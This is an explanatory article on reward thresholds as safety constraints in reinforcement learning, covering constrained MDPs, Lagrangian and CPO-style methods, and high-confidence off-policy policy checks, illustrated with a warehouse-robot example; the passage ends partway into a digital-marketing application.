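# Reward thresholds as safety constraints in reinforcement learning

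## What a reward threshold is and why it is called a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. Outside a simulator, some errors break equipment or injure people, so a subfield called safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep the system's behaviour within acceptable limits. A reward threshold is one of the simplest such limits. The user chooses a number, and any way of behaving whose average total reward falls below it counts as unsafe and is not allowed.

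A reward threshold is easy to set up as a safety constraint because the system already has a reward. It also makes the meaning of "safe" depend on what that reward measures.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The learning system is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, which is a single number. For a robot that carries goods around a warehouse, the state might include the robot's position, its load and the positions of nearby people, and the actions are motor commands. Its designers have given it a reward of +1 for each delivery and −100 for each collision. If the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical setting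 for reinforcement learning.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Running a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The *return* of that run is their sum, with later rewards usually shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no natural end. A warehouse shift ends, so the example can use γ = 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

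Two runs of the same policy rarely give the same return, because wheels slip, people step into aisles, and the policy itself may choose actions at random. The *expected return*, E(R), is a policy's average return over all the runs it could produce.

Suppose the robot has three possible policies. The careful one drives slowly, makes 8 deliveries a shift and never collides. The fast one makes 12 deliveries a shift but has a collision in 2% of shifts. Its return is 12 in a shift without a collision and 12 − 100 = −88 in a shift with one, for an average of 10. The idle one stays parked. The user sets the threshold α at 8.

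| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Shifts with a collision | Expected return | Reaches α = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0% | 8 | yes |
| Fast | 12 | 2% | 10 | yes |
| Idle | 0 | 0% | 0 | no |

The only robot that ever hits anything has the best score, and the only robot that fails the safety test is a stationary one.

### The constrained criterion

The best-known general statement of the idea comes from García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They define the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, during use, or both. One family of methods in their survey follows what they call the constrained criterion. Write Π for the set of all policies. The agent must find

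the π in Π that maximises E(R), subject to constraints c₁, c₂, …

where each constraint compares some quantity related to the return with a limit. The constraints cut Π down to a smaller set of allowed policies, Γ, and the problem becomes one of finding the best policy in Γ. The survey treats Γ as the space of safe policies. What "safe" means therefore depends entirely on which constraints the user writes down: a cap on the variance of the return, for instance, or a requirement that the agent can always get back to where it started.

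The case that García and Fernández call typical is a floor under the expected return:

E(R) ≥ α

They intend it for someone who already has a reasonably good policy, wants to improve it through exploration, and cannot accept an expected return below a given margin while exploring. In the warehouse, the careful robot's policy would be the one already in use (the *baseline policy*), and a manager who wants to maintain current performance would set α at or slightly below 8.

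The survey credits this constraint to Geibel's 2006 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*. The problem in that paper has an important difference, which is that it uses two reward functions. The agent maximises the expected return from the first, and the threshold applies to the expected return from the second. The standard name for such a problem is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). In Geibel's opening example, a battery-powered robot should collect as many items as possible without running out of energy. The first reward function covers items and the second covers energy.

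Geibel's earlier work separated danger from reward even more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) puts a user-specified limit on the probability of entering a fatal state. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) does the same for "error states", which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and defines the risk independently of the original reward. The survey's shorthand uses the letter R both for what the agent maximises and for what must stay above α, which obscures the fact that these are separate signals. Most later research has kept them separate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations, all of which put the limit on a separate safety cost or on a set of unsafe states.

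E(R) ≥ α is called a safety constraint largely because the "and/or" in the 2015 definition lets a guarantee of reasonable performance count as safety. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the term "safety" is heavily overloaded and separate four meanings: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people truly want, and openness to human intervention. They place the 2015 definition under the first two. A reward threshold is a performance guarantee written as a constraint. That may be enough for a shop's recommendation system, where the main risk is a fall in sales. If a machine works near people, however, someone has to show that it is also safe when it performs well.

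### When the threshold changes the outcome

When R is also the return that the agent maximises, the constraint E(R) ≥ α either leaves the best policy unchanged or makes the problem unsolvable. Let π* be a policy with the highest expected return. If any policy reaches the threshold, π* does too, because its expected return is at least as high, and the agent ends up with the policy it would have chosen anyway. Otherwise, no policy satisfies the constraint. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses this fact to check whether any policy can satisfy a single constraint of this kind, by maximising that reward and comparing the result with the threshold.

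In the warehouse, therefore, no value of α will get the careful robot chosen. If α is 8 or less, both working robots pass and the fast one wins. If α is above 8 and up to 10, only the fast robot, which collides, passes. If α is above 10, no robot passes. A manager who responded to a collision by raising the safety threshold would exclude the careful robot before the one that collides.

The constraint can have an effect only if something prevents the agent from reaching the policy that actually maximizes the constrained reward.

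Uncertainty can do that, because the agent has to estimate expected returns from a limited number of runs. Suppose an even faster setting makes 14 deliveries per shift and collides in 10% of shifts. Its expected return is 14 − 10 = 4, half that of the careful robot. But a trial of ten shifts has about a 35% chance of having no collisions, in which case the setting's estimated return is 14 and it looks like the best policy available. Requiring strong evidence that E(R) ≥ 8 would keep the agent from adopting it, since ten shifts without a collision cannot rule out a 10% collision rate.

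Several papers use "safe" in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the user's lower bound is at most δ, a small number that the user also chooses. It notes that calling a policy safe describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself. The bound is often the performance of a baseline policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses "safe policy improvement" for a guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the one that collected the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance be no lower than the baseline's minus a tolerance ζ. None of these definitions mentions harm; they protect the user against replacing a working policy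 with one that is worse as measured by reward.

The threshold also matters while the agent is still learning. Even if training ends at π*, the agent runs many other policies first, and in a real warehouse each of them drives a real robot. Here the constraint has to cover every policy the agent runs, which can rule out experiments that an unconstrained learner would have made. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this requirement to a separate cost signal, so each policy selected for execution must keep its expected cost within the limit. The paper notes that this does not bound the cost of every run. The same would hold for a reward threshold. Every policy tried in the warehouse could have an expected return above 8, and the robot could still have collisions.

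Finally, the agent may be maximising something else. Suppose the warehouse robot minimises its electricity use, subject to an expected return of at least 8 from deliveries and collisions. It would stay parked without the constraint, so the threshold forces it to work. The careful policy is then the best choice, provided that slow driving uses less power than fast driving. Geibel's paper distinguishes problems with a maximum cost, where the second signal is never positive and the threshold limits a loss, from problems with a minimum gain, where the second signal is never negative and the threshold requires a certain gain. It also allows mixtures of the two. A reward that adds deliveries and subtracts collisions is a mixture, so a threshold on it both limits damage and requires output. If a policy falls below the threshold, we cannot tell from the return alone whether it made too few deliveries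 or had too many collisions.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example in which the two signals conflict. An agent on the left can stay there for a reward of 0 under both signals, or move right, which earns +1 under the signal it maximises and −1 under the signal with the threshold. If only the immediate step counts and the threshold is 0, an agent that starts on the left must stay there, even though moving is best under the first signal. No single reward could produce this result, by the argument about π* above.

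### What has to be true of the reward

Four conditions must hold if the threshold α is to separate dangerous policies, which fall below it, from safe ones, which are at or above it.

1. Every harm lowers the reward. If the warehouse robot scrapes a shelf and no sensor registers it, or parks across a fire exit, the return stays the same and so does the verdict.
2. Harmless behaviour does not score as low as harmful behaviour. The idle robot breaks this one.
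3. Gains cannot buy off harms. The fast robot makes 4 more deliveries per shift than the careful one and pays 2 points per shift, on average, for its collisions. That leaves it 2 points ahead.
4. The average is what matters. An expected return of 10 describes no actual shift of the fast robot, which earns 12 on most days and −88 on about one day in fifty.

If harmless behaviour can score low, the test raises false alarms. The other failures are worse, because they let dangerous policies through.

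The assumptions look roughly reasonable in some settings. García and Fernández mention a 2009 competition in which programs learned to control a helicopter. Crashes carried very large negative rewards, so they argue that the entry with the highest total reward must also have kept crashes down. Leaving the helicopter on the ground earned no credit, and good flying was unlikely to make up for a crash. That argument depends largely on the size of the penalty. In the warehouse, a collision penalty of 300 instead of 100 would give the fast robot an expected return of 12 − 6 = 6, and the same threshold of 8 would exclude it.

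The survey also reproduces a small grid world from Geibel and Wysotzki in which the reward is much less informative. The agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Entering an error state ends the run but carries no negative reward. A run that ends in an error state therefore returns 0, as does a run that merely fails to reach a goal, so no threshold on the return can separate them. García and Fernández use the example to argue against measures of risk based on variance and on worst outcomes, but it applies equally to reward thresholds.

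Geibel himself questioned the use of averages in 2006. He wrote that one can argue that taking an expectation makes no sense for the battery robot, since its owner wants it never to run out of energy, or to do so only with some small permitted probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitably built constraint on an average can imply a constraint on a probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

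All four assumptions depend on the agent's objective matching the true one. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez state that without this match an agent cannot be safe, however good the algorithm. A threshold on the agent's objective does not protect against a mismatch, because it applies the same faulty measure again.

### The drawbacks that the survey itself lists

García and Fernández see an advantage in the constrained criterion, because exploring only among policies that satisfy the constraints seems a natural answer to the problem of safe exploration. But they close their discussion with three drawbacks, which apply to limits on both the return and its variance.

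The user has to choose α, and when the constraint is a floor under the return, a value that is too low admits bad policies, while one that is too high can exclude even the baseline. In the use described in the survey, the known performance of the policy already running is a natural starting point. Without a baseline, the user has to guess how much reward an acceptable policy should earn. The problem is harder in the warehouse example, because every α that admits the careful robot also admits the fast one.

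These methods also do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The expected return is the total reward from a run, averaged over many runs, so later deliveries can offset a disaster in the first minute of a shift. An agent can therefore meet a threshold on expected return without avoiding immediate danger. Elsewhere in the survey, García and Fernández say that the worst thing that can happen to an agent may have a high return in the long term but be fatal in the short term.

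The last drawback is that these methods equate risk with a return or variance on the wrong side of a limit, which García and Fernández judge unsuitable for most risky domains. (They describe the risky side as "greater" than the threshold, which fits variance, but a return is risky when it falls below the threshold.) In their summary table, they say more mildly that constraints on the return or its variance do not generalise to arbitrary domains. This is a strong concession, since their survey uses E(R) ≥ α as its typical example. A threshold can still stop performance from slipping below a known level, but anyone who wants it to detect danger as well has to argue for that separately for each reward function.

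## How the constrained problem is solved

A threshold requires a special algorithm only when it applies to a signal other than the reward the agent already maximises, because the policy with the highest reward may violate it.

### Several rewards, several thresholds

A constrained Markov decision process can have any number of reward functions, r₀, r₁, and so on up to rₙ. Write Rᵢ for the return of a run under rᵢ. The problem is to find the policy that

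maximises E(R₀), subject to E(R₁) ≥ α₁, …, E(Rₙ) ≥ αₙ.

Most of the safety literature sets an upper limit on a cost instead of a lower limit on a reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses this as its standard form. The two are the same problem with the sign reversed. Let c = −r₁ be the cost, C its total over a run, and d = −α₁ the cost limit. Then E(R₁) ≥ α₁ becomes E(C) ≤ d. For example, requiring R₁ to average at least −0.01 is the same as requiring C to average at most 0.01.

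So the mathematics is the same whether the constraint uses rewards or costs. Safety depends on whether the constrained signal contains anything besides harm. In the warehouse example, suppose r₀ counts deliveries and a shift has a cost of 1 if it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, with a limit of d = 0.01. Deliveries no longer offset collisions. The careful policy (8 deliveries, no collisions) meets the limit. The fast policy (12 deliveries, collisions in 2% of shifts) exceeds it, as does an even faster policy, which we can call reckless (14 deliveries, collisions in 10% of shifts).

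The manager could do better than the careful policy by tossing a coin before each shift and running the careful policy on heads and the fast one on tails. That averages 10 deliveries and a collision in 1% of shifts, which is exactly the limit. Constrained problems often have solutions that choose randomly between policies.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

A policy's expected return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. The standard way round this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its *occupancy measure* gives each pair of a state s and an action a the number

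x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes all these numbers add up to 1. The expected return is then just a weighted sum:

(1 − γ) E(Rᵢ) = the sum of x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions.

To be the occupancy measure of some policy, the numbers must be non-negative, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there from other states. These conditions also involve only weighted sums of the unknowns, so the whole problem is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves efficiently. The programme maximises the sum for r₀ while meeting these conditions and keeping each other sum at or above (1 − γ)αᵢ.

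Dividing x(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even a policy that remembers its whole history has the same occupancy measure as some policy that looks only at the current state, so nothing is lost by considering only policies of the second kind. It also cites a textbook result that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

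The linear programme is hard to solve for large problems because it has one unknown for every state and action. A robot with ten sensors, each with a hundred possible readings, has 10²⁰ states. Setting up the programme also requires knowing the transition probabilities.

### The two-state example

Szepesvári's left–right example is small enough to solve by hand. Staying on the left earns nothing, while moving earns +1 under r₀ but −1 under r₁. As before, only the first step counts (γ = 0) and the threshold on r₁ is 0. This time, some runs start on the right, where the agent can only stay and earns +1 under both rewards.

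Suppose 75% of runs start on the left. The unknowns are x(left, stay) and x(left, move), which must add to 0.75, and x(right, stay), which is 0.25. The objective is x(left, move) + 0.25, and the constraint is 0.25 − x(left, move) ≥ 0. The solution is x(left, move) = 0.25, which leaves 0.5 for staying. So on the left, the agent should stay with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and move with probability 1/3.

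This earns 0.5 under r₀. The only deterministic policy that reaches the threshold always stays, and it earns half as much.

The best policy also depends on where runs begin. If a share β of runs start on the left, and β is at least one half, the best probability of staying is (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 at β = 0.6 and 8/9 at β = 0.9. An ordinary MDP has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting point, but here the best behaviour in one state depends on how many other runs started elsewhere. This is a concern for safety because every run that moves from the left loses 1 under r₁, and the average reaches the threshold only because the runs on the right offset that loss.

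An engineer might prefer a deterministic policy, one that does not choose actions at random. Szepesvári points out that people are reluctant to accept randomness where they expect decisions to be accountable and explainable, as in autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether there is a deterministic policy that meets all the thresholds is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm does this efficiently in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

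The proof, from a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg, expresses the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a case of this check. The problem is to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Each point becomes a state, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves home. With N points, a full round trip brings the agent home every N steps, for a return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). One threshold on the reward and another on its negative require the return to equal that value, so a deterministic policy meets both only if it follows such a trip.

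### Putting a price on the constraint

For large problems, most methods go back to ordinary reinforcement learning and charge the agent for breaking the constraint. The charge is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is never negative. For one cost, the agent maximises

E(R₀) − λ(E(C) − d).

The term λd is the same for every policy, so this amounts to maximising the return from a single combined reward, r₀ − λc. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. The *primal-dual* algorithm looks for the right price while it learns:

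1. Start with some λ, often 0, and form the combined reward r₀ − λc.
2. Improve the policy on that reward with any standard learning method.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost, E(C).
4. Change λ by a small step size times E(C) − d. This raises the price if the policy breaks the limit and lowers it if there is slack. If the result is negative, set λ to 0.
5. Repeat from the combined reward.

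The original warehouse reward used a penalty of this kind, fixed in advance at 100. The table gives each policy's combined score at several penalty values.

| λ | Careful | Fast | Reckless | Best policy | Its collision rate (limit 1%) | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | reckless | 10% | up |
| 100 | 8 | 10 | 4 | fast | 2% | up |
| 190 | 8 | 8.2 | −5 | fast | 2% | up |
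| 210 | 8 | 7.8 | −7 | careful | 0% | down |

Training that starts at λ = 0 begins with the most dangerous policy of all and drops it only once the price has risen far enough. Nothing in the algorithm holds the early policies to the limit. (Methods that do so are a separate subject.)

The Lagrange multiplier then rises above 200, and the best policy switches from fast to careful. The multiplier falls back below 200, and the best policy switches back to fast, never settling on the coin toss between them. At exactly 200, the careful policy, the fast policy and every mixture of the two score 8, so the correct multiplier alone does not determine the correct policy.

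Two things make the swings worse in real training. λ is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the policy breaks the limit and starts to fall only after the policy has overcorrected. The estimates of the collision rate are also noisy. If the algorithm tests the fast policy for 50 shifts, there is about a 36% chance that no collision occurs, in which case the algorithm lowers λ even though the policy breaks the limit.

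The flipping averages out correctly. In the warehouse, λ rises and falls by equal steps around 200, so training spends half its time on each policy, which matches the coin toss. Most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods rely on this kind of averaging and cover the *mixture policy*, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each run. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the mixture takes a great deal of memory and that any single policy drawn from it may violate the constraints badly. Engineers normally keep only the last policy, which is practical to deploy. But the classic proofs do not cover it, and in the warehouse it is the fast policy, which runs at twice the collision limit, about half the time.

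### The first deep-learning methods

Two papers from 2017 and 2018 applied constraints to neural network policies, and researchers still compare new methods with them or build on them.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training, not just the final one, within the limit or close to it. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost, rather than relying on a slowly adjusted penalty weight. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must be close because the predictions ignore that a new policy visits different states, so they are accurate enough only if the two policies are similar. The parameter δ caps the average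 difference between them.

The paper also proves how wrong a single update can go. The new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γk / (1 − γ)²

where k is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then going back to the old policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term comes to about 1,400k. If the cost is never more than 1 per step, no policy can have an expected cost above 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when k is below about 0.07. Actual violations may be much smaller, but the theorem does not promise that. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would guarantee the limit itself, and judged its steps too small to be practical.

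*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) also subtracts a penalty, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward. Despite the title, the constraint applies to this separate penalty signal and not to the reward. A *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, learns the value of the combined reward and guides the policy. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the constraint, assuming that any policy whose penalty can't be lowered by small changes already meets it. They do not prove that the resulting policy is the best one available.

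They tested the method on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, and compared it with fixed prices. Three of the six show how the results varied (torque first, then reward):

| Robot | No penalty (λ = 0) | Fixed λ = 0.1 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
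| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 did not help with one robot and severely impaired another, which supports adjusting the weight. The evidence that adjusting it works is weaker. Three of the six robots ended slightly above the limit, a result Tessler and colleagues call "near feasible", and Walker2d did better on both reward and the constraint with no penalty.

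Szepesvári thinks the usual choice of speeds is backwards. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. When λ moved quickly and the policy slowly, the policy converged to one half. When λ moved slowly and the policy quickly, as in Tessler and colleagues' method, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He concedes that he has not seen a complete proof for his own version. His result probably conflicts with the 2018 theorem because proofs of this type usually require the best policy to change smoothly with λ, and it jumps in his example, as it does in the warehouse.

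### Proofs about the policy that people deploy

Much of the work from 2026 tries to remove that jump. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the square of the violation. This makes the weight on cost equal to λ plus a constant times the current violation, so the weight rises immediately when a policy goes over the limit and falls when there is slack. In the warehouse, with λ at 200, the weight would be above 200 for a policy that ran the fast setting more than half the time and below 200 for one that ran it less, so the coin toss is now the single best policy.

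They prove that the last policy comes within an error ε of both the best reward and the thresholds after a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore takes up to 64 times as many updates. The proof covers small problems and simple policies but not neural networks, which they tested on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They report results comparable to CPO and to PPO-Lag, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with the learning algorithm PPO.

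The same group's October paper on last-iterate convergence instead gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, so the best policy shifts gradually from fast to careful as the weight on the constraint rises. Lu and colleagues reduce the work to roughly 1/ε^3.5, provided that training begins from a good initial policy. At that rate, halving the error takes about 11 times as much work. They also drop an assumption common in earlier proofs, that a run could begin in any state, which in the warehouse would include starting a shift at full speed a metre from a person. The proofs still don't cover neural networks.

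Other papers change the update of the multiplier λ directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop, like a thermostat, and replaces the running total with a controller that also estimates and corrects for disturbances. The usual update is a special case of this method, which was tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case where a neural network has to learn a separate multiplier for every state. This makes the oscillation worse, and the paper again uses a squared penalty to counter it. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the same change makes λ steadier and speeds up the approach to the safety limit for policies built on diffusion models, which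 turn random noise into an action step by step.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid using a changing penalty weight λ. They study tasks that never end, where the constraint applies to the long-run average cost per step. A limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce a limit on that average. Each change in λ changes the reward that the agent plans with, which weakens the guarantees, so they add the running total of violations to the state instead. The reward function then stays fixed, and the penalty for further cost depends on how far over the limit the agent already is.

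For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that after T steps the total reward lost during learning and the total constraint violation are, with high probability, each at most √T, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so their averages per step shrink towards zero as T grows. They believe theirs is the first efficient algorithm to achieve this without stronger assumptions about how the states connect.

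However, the total violation is a net figure, so shifts under the limit offset shifts over it. If the limit is one collision per hundred shifts and the warehouse robot has a collision after a hundred clean shifts, the method applies no penalty, because the running total is still not above zero.

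## Checking a new policy against the threshold before using it

Training can produce a policy that appears to beat the threshold α but falls below it in use, because the estimate of its return comes from limited data. The warehouse manager could test the new policy by running it for a month, but if the policy is bad, the robot will spend that month below the threshold. Several methods instead judge a new policy before it runs on a real robot, using records like those the manager already has from past shifts under the old policy.

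### A limit on the chance of a bad policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced the definition of a safe algorithm as one that proposes a policy whose performance is below α with probability at most δ (5%, for example). The algorithm may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly a partially observable one. The guarantee must also hold however the user tunes the algorithm.

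The algorithm can return "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in use. An algorithm that always returned this result would be perfectly safe, so a safety guarantee of this kind is useful only if the algorithm also finds improvements from a realistic amount of data.

Testing many policies on the same data raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Suppose the manager tests 20 policies whose expected returns are all below α, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. Their algorithm uses one fifth of the runs to choose a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once. The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if the bound is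 at least α.

The search predicts which policies will pass the coming test and picks the one with the highest estimated return among them. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. With little data, the search tends to find policies that do very well on the search runs and then fail the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the mixture gives each policy half the weight, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever the new policy does.

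A company may want to repeat the procedure as new data come in. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5% and a new policy every week, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks, so it guarantees nothing about the whole period, even though the 5% limit still holds for each week. Setting δ to 0.25% for each test would keep the limit at 5% over all 20 weeks, but each test would need more data.

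### Estimating a return without running the policy

The records come from the old policy, but the test concerns the new one. Using one policy's data to estimate another's return is *off-policy evaluation*, and the method here is *importance sampling*. It multiplies the return of each recorded run by a weight, which is large if the new policy would have been more likely to produce that run and small if it would have been less likely:

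weighted return = R × [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, and there is one ratio for every step. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and we don't need to know them.

Suppose the old policy drives fast down an aisle 20% of the time and the new one 40% of the time. Each fast aisle has a ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each slow aisle has a ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In a shift with a single aisle, the average weighted return equals the new policy's expected return, which is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times the return from driving fast plus 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 times the return from driving slowly.

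The estimate is less reliable for longer runs because the ratios multiply. In a shift with 20 aisles, a typical record has 4 fast aisles and 16 slow ones, and its weight is 0.16. A shift with 20 fast aisles would have a weight of about a million. The estimate is right on average only because a few very rare records have enormous weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* describes a refinement that reduces the estimate's variation by weighting each reward only for the actions taken up to that point.

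Importance sampling also can't evaluate actions that the old policy never takes. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so such actions add nothing to the estimate, as if they always led to the worst possible result. This is cautious, but it means the manager can't use records of a robot that never drives fast to justify driving fast. To get evidence about driving fast, the manager has to let the old policy do it now and then, and accept any collisions that result.

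### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound.

*Student's t-test* is the simplest. It takes the average of the n weighted returns and subtracts a margin:

lower bound = average − t × s/√n

where s is their standard deviation and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.66 for 100 runs and 95% confidence. Suppose the average is 9, the standard deviation is 5 and α is 8. With 100 runs, the margin is 1.66 × 5/10 = 0.83, the bound is about 8.2 and the policy passes. With 50 runs, the margin is about 1.19, the bound is about 7.8 and the policy fails. The estimate is 9 in both cases, but 50 runs are not enough evidence for it.

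The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and computes the average of each. The bound is taken from the low end of these averages, with corrections for bias and skew.

A *concentration inequality* is a theorem about how far an average can stray from the true mean. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived one for weighted returns. When every value has the same cap c, it becomes

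lower bound = average − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where any weighted return above c counts as c. Capping can only lower the true mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the real one. The method uses one twentieth of the data to choose a good cap and the rest to compute the bound.

The cap makes the lower bound much tighter. In one experiment on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the average of 100,000 weighted returns was 0.191. The largest was about 316, but in principle one could have reached about 2.5 billion. The widely used Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative. The new inequality, which uses the cap, gave 0.154.

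Only the concentration inequality makes the algorithm safe by the 2015 definition. Thomas and colleagues call the other two versions *semi-safe*, meaning that they would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true. The t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true with enough runs. The bootstrap assumes that future results will have the same distribution as the recorded ones. Both need less data than the concentration inequality. In the worked example, the concentration inequality would subtract about 1.4 for the spread alone, so the policy with an estimate of 9 would fail even with 100 runs.

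Thomas and colleagues checked the error rates on artificial data, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values and 100,000 trials. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality made no errors. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% with large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. They chose a distribution with occasional very high values because weighted returns have them too. A small sample usually misses the highest values, which makes the estimate too low and the test too strict, but if the rare values are disastrously low, missing them makes the estimate too high.

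### When the rare event is a collision

Suppose the manager tests the fast robot (12 deliveries a shift, collisions in 2% of shifts) directly, so all the weights are 1. With the higher collision penalty of 300, its expected return is 6, so it should fail the test at α = 8.

A trial of 100 shifts contains no collision 13% of the time. In that case every recorded return is 12 and the standard deviation is 0, which gives the following lower bounds:

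| Method | 95% lower bound after 100 shifts without a collision | Reaches α = 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 12 | yes |
| Bootstrap | 12 | yes |
| Concentration inequality | about −14 | no |

When the records contain no collision, the t-test subtracts nothing from the average return because the returns don't vary, and the bootstrap has no collisions to resample. A single collision would lower the t-test's bound to about 4, and the robot would fail. The robot therefore passes the t-test 13% of the time, although the user asked for at most 5%. Rarer, more severe accidents make this error more likely. A robot that collides in 0.1% of shifts, where each collision lowers the return by 6,000, also has an expected return of 6, but 100 shifts contain no collision 90% of the time.

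The concentration inequality handles this correctly because it depends on the range of possible returns, here from −288 to 12, and not just on the returns in the records. But even a robot with a perfect record would need about 650 shifts to pass, which is nearly two years at one shift a day. The guarantee also requires the range to include the worst possible return. If the manager assumes that no shift can return less than 0, the calculation excludes collisions and the theorem no longer applies.

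### What happened in digital marketing

The main application in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a Fortune 50 company. Each run was one user's series of up to 20 interactions. At each interaction, the policy used 31 numbers describing the user to choose between two classes of advertisement, and it received a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Random choices led to a click only about 0.38% of the time.

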